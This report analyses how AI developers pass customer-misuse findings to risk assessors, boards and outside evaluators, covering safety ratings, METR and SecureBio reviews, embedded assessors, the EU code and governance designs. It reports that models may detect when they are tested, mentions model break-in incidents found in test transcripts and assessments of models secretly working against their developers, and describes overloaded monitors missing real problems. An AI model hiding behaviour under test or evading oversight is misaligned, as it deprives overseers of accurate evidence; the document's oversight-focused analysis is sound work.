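Reuters had seen an earlier draft containing two admissions that matter more to a director. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic conceded its models may detect when someone is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release. If tests can miss an ability, the staff who monitor customers may be the first to see it, so a board that took those admissions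 seriously would want to hear from those staff directly.

A long list of risks isn't good evidence of close supervision, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who later lose money. Investors also can't learn how often criminals have misused Claude, or how much of that misuse the board knows about, from a warning that it could happen.

OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a prospectus by early December, so investors have no comparable account of how its board oversees risk.

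### How much should a board read?

The Blue Bell case is a strong argument for giving directors detailed reports. If executives send only their conclusions, the board will hear that the risk is low and safeguards are improving, with nothing to check that against. A director who reads the misuse cases might notice that three users got past the point at which the risk assessment assumes novices fail. Directors from outside the company may also ask an obvious question that everyone inside has stopped asking.

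But outside directors work part-time, and Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Even Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living, called the 186-page August report "a rough one to fully get through". If investigators added several hundred case files, directors would probably read only the summary, which the executives would have approved, and the company could still truthfully say that the board had received everything.

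Detailed reports can also give directors false assurance. The February Risk Report that Anthropic's directors and trustees received relied on biological classifiers that were not running for the company's contractors. A right to demand documents would not have helped much, because the people who wrote the report didn't know about the gap either. Directors could have caught the problem only by asking for proof that the classifiers were running everywhere, and a confidently written report gives them little reason to ask.

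Who chooses a report's contents probably matters more than its length. Directors would learn more from two pages on the misuse cases that fit the current assessment worst, picked by the investigators, than from a chart of monthly bans. Executives may resist sending such a memo because shareholders preparing a lawsuit can ask to inspect board papers. Since Delaware narrowed its inspection law in 2025, formal board papers are most of what those shareholders can get, so a frank account of a near miss could become their best evidence. At Blue Bell, though, the shareholders' claim could proceed because the minutes contained no such account.

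## How do outside raters and reviewers judge these arrangements?

The main public ratings of AI developers score monitoring and governance separately, so a company can do fairly well on both without a rule that connects the two. Reviewers with access to internal documents could look for such a rule, but so far they have mostly examined what models can do or might do on their own, and have paid much less attention to how companies respond when customers misuse the models.

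### The AI Safety Index

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the experts public documents, news reports and the companies' survey answers, collected up to 3 June. Five companies answered the survey. It was the first time xAI had not answered.

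These are the grades of the five companies discussed earlier that the panel rated, overall and in the four most relevant domains.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
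| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |

Four indicators are closely related to the hand-off from investigators to risk assessors. In the safety frameworks domain, "risk treatment" includes continuous monitoring and "risk governance" includes clear ownership of risks. A new indicator under current harms covers how a company responded to publicly reported incidents, and one under information sharing covers reports of serious incidents to governments. Reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, and the institute averages the domain scores. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, risk governance would make up about 4% of the overall grade, and all four indicators together about 12%.

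None of the 37 indicators is about updating a risk assessment after misuse. The risk assessment domain covers capability tests, uplift trials, outside testing and bug bounties, which are mostly ways to find out what a model can do before customers get it.

The experts can still notice gaps in a company's process. They complained that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which makes its thresholds effectively non-binding. At Google DeepMind, they could not tell which internal body can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both criticisms concern what happens after assessors reach a judgement. An expert could also ask how a case gets from investigators to assessors.

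### Credit for both halves at OpenAI

OpenAI's results show how easily a rater could overlook the hand-off from investigators to advisers. The institute counts OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use among the company's achievements, and recommends that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). These comments cover what the investigators publish and what the advisers can decide, but not whether the advisers hear from the investigators.

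A rater can also credit OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on each count, since it lists human monitoring among its safeguards and sets out who advises and who decides. It doesn't specify who must bring a misuse finding to SAG, and adding that would improve OpenAI's grade only if a reviewer happened to look for it.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks in more detail and last updated its ratings in July 2026. In a December 2025 paper, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

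Stelling and colleagues examined what the frameworks commit each company to do. This approach suits misuse findings because a reader can check whether the text includes a duty to pass them on. But the frameworks are scored one criterion at a time. A high total would show that a company has promised many of the right things, but a finding could still fail to get from the people carrying out one promise to those carrying out another.

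The Index and SaferAI's ratings are also not fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for the Index's safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own panel decides the grades. Good marks from both are therefore weaker confirmation than good marks from two separately designed ratings.

Scores can also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues published theirs before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and before Google issued version 3.1 of its framework in April.

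### Do ratings reward good writing?

A developer could object that these ratings measure its publications rather than its practices. If its investigators worked alongside its risk assessors and discussed every serious case with them, it would get no credit unless it said so publicly. A competitor with an excellent published policy would score higher, even if its staff ignored that policy.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies claim, has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and finds it difficult to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. In the previous edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute reported that reviewers saw a persistent gap between companies' published governance frameworks and what they did (Future of Life Institute, 2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that the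 scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

Raters reply that they can score only what companies choose to disclose. This is a fair answer about the hand-off. Developers have good reasons to keep case files secret, but publishing a rule that investigators must report certain cases within two days would not help an attacker. A company that has such a rule and wants credit for it can publish it.

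The reply is less convincing as a defence of the grades themselves. Anthropic ranked first in July, and the institute named its classifiers as one of the industry's constructive attempts to prevent extreme harm. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. The panel could not have learned this from public documents, and a survey answer would have revealed it only if Anthropic had already found the gap and chosen to mention it.

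### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy that was not available to the public. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to update the public document, and it promised another review if the changes materially affected its opinion. This suggests that outside criticism can lead a developer to rewrite a risk assessment, which no misuse finding is publicly known to have done.

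METR's review of the August report's misalignment section was more modest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

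By November, METR had much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer of biological misuse would need similar access to argue that the overall rating is right but the judgment about the threshold may be wrong.

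All four reviews cover what models can do or might do by themselves, not misuse by customers. However, one by-product of METR's work is relevant to misuse. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins by its models, it missed a set from tests with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the missing set in August while compiling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, that predated the three already disclosed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

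Anthropic found that incident because someone outside the company was about to receive the raw records. Outside requests for records could also help with misuse. If a reviewer asked for a list of every closed biology investigation, staff would have to compile one, and either side could compare it with the cases in the Risk Report.

### Has anyone outside reviewed the biology chapter?

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*, a digest of recent articles, includes the review and SecureBio's description of it as "the first of its kind". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, calls the review a pilot and says SecureBio is now reviewing the same section of the August report.

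SecureBio's biosecurity specialists are examining the part of Anthropic's risk assessment for which misuse findings matter most, but they have the least access of the company's outside evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the first, where evaluators carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review.

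SecureBio could not have learned about the classifier gap from even the unredacted February chapter, because its authors had not yet discovered the gap. The chapter also could not have included any misuse cases they did not know about.

MCNAIR has reviewed a related document, Anthropic's chemical and biological risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already assumes that this model can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so the open question was whether it could replace expert researchers. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside partners, run more evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last added an automated test for the expert threshold in May. Evidence from customers becomes more valuable when models improve and the tests stay the same, but MCNAIR mainly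 recommended better tests.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
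| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
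| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's first assessments don't cover misuse by customers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying they focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

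METR's role at Anthropic is broad enough to include misuse. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could ask investigators which misuse cases they had sent to those teams, and compare the answer with what the teams say they received. But the METR employees can't see customer data, and a misuse case file is mostly a customer's exchanges with Claude. They would probably have to rely on summaries, which are enough to find out whether a case reached the assessors but not to judge what it showed.

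The rules on talking to staff and publishing what they say would matter a great deal to an investigator who wanted to tell an outside assessor that nobody had ever asked for her biology cases. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR could then publish its findings without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, and METR could dispute these in public without revealing what they covered.

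An OpenAI employee with a complaint might not be on the list of employees whom Apollo, the outside assessor, can talk to freely. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This gives Apollo some leverage, but an employee who is nervous about complaining would probably keep quiet once she learned that Apollo had to tell the company.

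Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. An informal hand-off of a misuse finding might be recorded only in Slack. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

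Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers as well. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come largely from the assessors' own announcements. The article also points out that the three people who earlier investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

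Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners. According to Reuters, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

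### Audits required by law

ITPro reports that OpenAI's agreements also support its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, but Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute already gives its reviewers the relevant provisions of the Illinois, California and New York laws as background.

How much an audit reveals about misuse findings will depend on the standard the auditors use. An auditor who checks Anthropic only against its own framework could discover that a serious case never reached the people who write the Risk Report and still have to record full compliance. If a written rule required serious cases to be passed on by a deadline, the auditor could pick twenty closed investigations and check when each one reached the assessors.

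## Which governance designs make one person or body clearly responsible?

An auditor can check whether a misuse finding reached the risk assessors on time only if somebody was responsible for sending it and somebody else for answering. A developer could assign these responsibilities by putting one executive in charge of each kind of risk, setting up a standing committee, adopting the "three lines of defence" model used in finance, or appointing a chief risk officer for the whole company. An executive for each risk and a chief risk officer both make one person responsible for deciding how to respond to a finding. A committee does so only if one member has the final say. The three lines model is better at exposing a lost finding than at deciding what to do about it, so a developer would probably want to combine it with one of the other designs.

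### One executive for each risk

One design makes a different senior executive responsible for each type of risk, such as biological or cyber risk. Investigators then know whom to contact, and that executive can't plausibly claim that a colleague was handling the case. An executive who is also a specialist may see immediately that the activity on a banned account contradicts the risk assessment.

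OpenAI comes closest to this design, with separate research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has one officer for its whole scaling policy, who shares the final judgement with the chief executive. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) advises against splitting responsibility for managing AI risk between two or more executives, because doing so can dilute it.

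In a June proposal aimed mainly at the US government, Anthropic (2026) argued that the law should make developers name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying out their safety framework. Developers would also have to certify every year that they had followed the framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation. A named officer would have a personal reason to ask investigators what they had found, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to tell the officer about misuse. It would also require risk reports to cover offensive hacking, which Anthropic's own Risk Reports leave out.

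The design works badly for cases that involve two kinds of risk. It also depends heavily on one person, who may be unavailable or eager to see the next model launched.

### A standing committee

A committee of investigators, red-teamers and risk assessors could meet every week or two to review recent cases. Working together helps because no single team can both reconstruct what a user did and judge what it implies about a capability threshold. Of the four designs, a committee is also the most likely to notice a pattern across many unremarkable bans, if someone puts those bans on the agenda.

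OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has some of these features. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called it "a cross-functional body" that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. OpenAI also wrote that the teams who monitor use and enforce its policies "feed the learnings back to the upstream safety teams", which included the Preparedness team. That is one of the clearest public statements by a developer that such a hand-off happens, but OpenAI didn't specify which lessons are passed on, who receives them or how soon. It made the statement two months before version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and well before the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team.

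Committee members can share responsibility so thinly that none of them feels it. Schuett quotes a common complaint from finance: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A committee can also postpone a hard question to its next meeting and leave its members feeling that they dealt with it. The usual remedy is to have the members advise and the chair decide, so that one person is responsible for the decision.

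### Three lines of defence

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most detailed account of how AI developers could use the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and run the products and manage the risks those products create. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports directly to the board.

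The model's origins are obscure. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it to banks. In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

Misuse investigators would fit best in the first line, since closing dangerous accounts is part of running the product, and risk assessors belong in the second. Misuse findings therefore have to pass from the first line to the second. Critics of the three lines model have found a weakness at this point, because people in the second line may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

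One purpose of internal audit, the third line, is to find risks that nobody is handling. Schuett gives the example of two teams that each wrongly assume the other is handling a risk, and argues that internal auditors could notice such gaps because they look at the whole system. He says internal audit would also give the directors an independent ally inside the company.

Whether the model works is much less certain. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the research he cites in its favour covers only internal audit. In one small study of multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The model also failed to prevent several past scandals, though the companies involved may have applied it badly. Schuett concedes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that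 internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the individual auditors.

In 2022, Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal auditors but showed no sign of using the full model, and that research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind appeared not to have adopted it either. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Among the companies discussed here, Microsoft comes closest to using the model, because its internal auditors oversee its framework.

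Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, audits of the surrounding systems (such as monitoring and incident response) and audits of governance (such as who may decide and how staff escalate issues). Governance audits cost the least, delay launches the least and stay valid the longest. An audit of misuse hand-offs would have to cover both governance and the monitoring systems. It would also have to be fairly frequent, because Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A yearly audit could reveal that a misuse finding was lost only after three more major models had been released.

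### A chief risk officer

A chief risk officer oversees every kind of risk in the company and doesn't run any of its products. In Schuett's version, the officer is the single point of accountability for how the company manages risk and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting directly to the board is the design's best feature, because an officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can still raise the issue with the directors.

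A chief risk officer could also take responsibility for cases that don't fit elsewhere. For example, if an investigator found an alarming propaganda operation using the company's model, and the company had no risk threshold for persuasion, the officer could consider whether it should add one.

The weakness of this design is that an officer who also handles currency risk, lawsuits and data centre fires may never see the evidence of misuse, such as a user's conversation about cell cultures. Schuett found that risk teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with risks to the business, including litigation and bad publicity. Such a team might treat a misuse finding mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

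Banks have used the role for many years. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest equivalent at an AI developer, but that job covers only one policy.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about roles than most company policies. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines four responsibilities for "systemic" risks, which include biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The code doesn't mention misuse investigation teams, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

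| Responsibility | Who could hold it, according to the code | What they would do with a misuse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Hear about serious findings and ask what changed |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | Ban the users, fix the safeguards and send the finding on |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Reassess the risk and answer the investigators |
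| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Check whether findings arrived and got an answer |

This closely resembles the three lines of defence with a board above them, but two of the roles overlap. Owners manage "the systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", while the support and monitoring executive's job includes conducting risk assessments. If investigators find a novice who got too far, the head of research and the chief risk officer could each think the other should reopen the rating. A company that follows the code would still have to write down which of them decides.

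The code also requires boards to monitor whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". The last matters most here. An assessor who isn't allowed to see case files, or even summaries of them, arguably lacks a resource that the code requires. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture, and one suggested sign is that staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports.

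Other parts of the code connect monitoring to risk assessment more directly. Signatories must monitor their models after release partly to find out whether the risks are still acceptable. The suggested methods include collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions, which is much of what misuse investigators do. If a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting a model's risks, it must update its report on the model. OpenAI promises to do this in its compliance document, but every signatory of the safety chapter has made the same promise.

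The code's examples of such grounds include near misses, meaning situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. A novice whom investigators banned partway through developing a pathogen would arguably count. The legal reporting deadlines wouldn't apply, because nobody was hurt, but the company could still have to reconsider its judgement. The code requires this only "within a reasonable amount of time" and doesn't specify who must tell the assessors.

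The EU's AI Office, which supervises the code, has encouraged companies to make this connection. At a meeting of signatories on 17 July 2026, it presented ways that studying how people use a model can contribute to risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

### Who has signed, and how they say they comply

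The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, so companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

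Anthropic says it uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The officer named in the voluntary policy therefore does not have to hold any of the code's four responsibilities. OpenAI's equivalent, its Frontier Governance Framework, covers released models and some internal models where the concern is that they might evade oversight.

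Each signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The office's staff may therefore know who is responsible for what at some companies when the public does not.

A developer that wants to make responsibility clearer can draw on METR's (2025) sample framework for a hypothetical developer, which has a section on defining responsibilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents the frameworks of five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, alongside the code's measures on decisions and responsibility.

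### The rules that any design needs

A developer could adopt any of these designs and still lose track of a finding, because an organisation chart doesn't specify what an investigator should do with a case. The developer would also need a one-page set of rules for handling cases.

Investigators need a rule for which findings to pass on. It should cover any case in which someone without training got substantial help in an area that has a capability threshold, and any case that contradicts an assumption in the current risk assessment. This would be a better test than severity, which measures only urgency. The assessors should give investigators a list of the assumptions so they can recognize cases that contradict them. Someone should also review the ordinary bans as a group once a quarter.

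The rule should name the recipient by job title and set deadlines, perhaps two working days for a brief notice and four for a memo. Both should go to an address that belongs to a person or a rota. OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread for more than a day in an inbox for tips from the public.

The recipient must then answer in writing by a fixed date, and may change the assessment, leave it alone, or ask for specified evidence by a second date. Leaving it alone is acceptable if the recipient gives reasons, such as that the model's advice was wrong or that the user turned out to be a trained chemist. If the recipient doesn't answer in time, the memo should go automatically to the next person up, so that the investigator doesn't have to decide whether to embarrass a superior.

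Every notice, memo and answer belongs in a log with dates and names. The auditor should start from the list of closed investigations and check the log for each qualifying case, because a case that nobody passed on won't be in the log. Gomez and colleagues list tiered access among the ways to protect sensitive material during an audit. With tiered access, most auditors could see the dates and decisions, and only a few would need to open a customer's conversations.

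A deputy needs the same authority as the owner, and should take over without special permission when the owner is away or has a conflict of interest. An investigator whose superior blocks a memo needs permission to send it directly to the auditor or the board's risk committee.

These rules would make some existing protections more useful. For example, if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a deadline for telling the risk assessors about misuse, missing it would breach the policy. Staff could report the breach through Anthropic's existing channels, the board would hear about it in its quarterly update, and the yearly outside review could check for it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund make a similar point about procedural promises in general. They suggest that Anthropic could add some with relatively little downside, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models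 above a certain capability level.

### An invented case in two designs

In this invented case, a classifier flags three accounts that share a payment card on a Monday, day 0. The users, who seem to have no scientific training, have asked a model about successive stages of making a dangerous pathogen. The model refused most of their questions but answered some. The developer's risk assessment assumes that novices get stuck at the second stage, but these users appear to have reached the third.

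The developer has adopted the rules above. In one version, one executive is responsible for biological risk and must answer a memo within five working days. In the other, a committee meets every second Monday and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who has five working days to decide. The committee met on the morning of day 0, a few hours before the alert. In both versions, the board must hear of the outcome within two working days.

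| Step | One executive | Standing committee |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators ban the accounts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| They send a short notice | Day 2, to the executive | Day 2, to the chair |
| They send a memo, with a biologist's opinion | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| The committee first discusses it | – | Day 14 |
| The committee makes a recommendation | – | Day 28 |
| Someone decides on the risk assessment | Day 11 | Day 35 |
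| The board hears | Day 15 | Day 37 |

The executive decides more than three weeks sooner. She withdraws the assumption about the second stage, raises the rating provisionally and orders a test with novices.

The committee is slower partly because it does a useful check of what the model told the users. On day 14 a red-teamer reads the exchanges and suspects that the model's answer about the third stage was wrong, so the users may not have got as far as they thought. The committee asks a laboratory specialist to check. On day 28 it learns that the answer was half right, and recommends a smaller change than the executive made. The executive could have learned most of this by day 11 if she had consulted the same red-teamer. The committee could have acted that week if its chair were able to make provisional decisions between meetings.

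Both versions can stall before anyone writes a memo. A reviewer who misses the shared payment card will see three unrelated people who each asked only one or two worrying questions. The biologist may also be busy with a launch.

After the memo, the executive's process stalls if she is away and nobody has told the deputy, or if a product manager persuades her to wait for the next regular report. The committee's process is more likely to stall because the committee keeps asking for more studies, such as one on day 28 and another on day 42, without anyone refusing to decide.

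In either version, the board notice can fail if it is required only when the rating changes. An executive who decides to leave the rating unchanged would have nothing to report, and the directors would never learn that the question had come up. Whether the board must be told should therefore depend on the kind of finding, regardless of what the executive decides.

Without the written rules, both designs would still produce a ban on day 0. Neither would guarantee anything after that.

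### Would these designs work in practice?

A single owner can become a bottleneck, and commercial colleagues can put pressure on one person more easily than on a committee. The evidence for this comes mostly from banks. Schuett cites critics who found that second-line staff were often too close to the people making the profits and took on their attitude to risk. To prevent this, the EU code requires that the executive responsible for support and monitoring not run research or products.

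A deputy and a deadline deal with most of the bottleneck but do less to protect the executive from pressure. Written reasons help a little, because an executive who gives in to a product manager has to record a technical justification that an auditor can read. It would help more if only the board could dismiss the executive. A committee doesn't fully protect against pressure either. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members of SAG and can reject their advice.

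Company lawyers may also worry that if people later die, plaintiffs will ask for any memo warning that a novice got past the second stage. That legal risk is real, and some executives would rather hear such warnings by phone than have them in writing. But signatories of the EU code must already keep their documentation on serious incidents for at least five years and keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. Many of the potentially damaging records will exist anyway, and a dated explanation of why the company left its rating unchanged is probably easier to defend than no record. When shareholders sued the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the lack of any record of warnings in the board's minutes helped their case. That case concerned food safety, and no court has yet tested the analogy on an AI developer.

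It would be a mistake for a company to send every memo through its legal department so that the memos count as confidential legal advice, because outside assessors would no longer see them. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for instance, excludes legally privileged material.

Fixed triggers could also give assessors more cases than they can review. When Anthropic's monitors flagged more training environments than its staff could check, reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. If assessors received a memo for every banned account, which at Anthropic would mean hundreds a year for cyber misuse alone, they would probably start making the same mistake.

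The triggers therefore have to be narrow. A rule that covers only untrained users who got substantial help, or cases that contradict a written assumption, should produce at most a few memos a month, though nobody outside the companies has the figures to check this. The developer could start with a narrow rule and have someone read a random sample of the excluded cases each quarter. The rule is too narrow if the sample repeatedly includes cases the assessors wish they had seen. Fifty nearly identical "no change" replies in a row would probably mean that the rule is too broad or that the assessors have stopped reading the memos.

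Developers' own records give good evidence of the problem these designs address. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's responders understood the main facts about an alert but let the run continue because nobody had to justify doing so. The evidence that any of the four designs would fix this problem is much weaker. It comes from limited research on banks and other industries, and no developer has published results from trying one of the designs on misuse findings.
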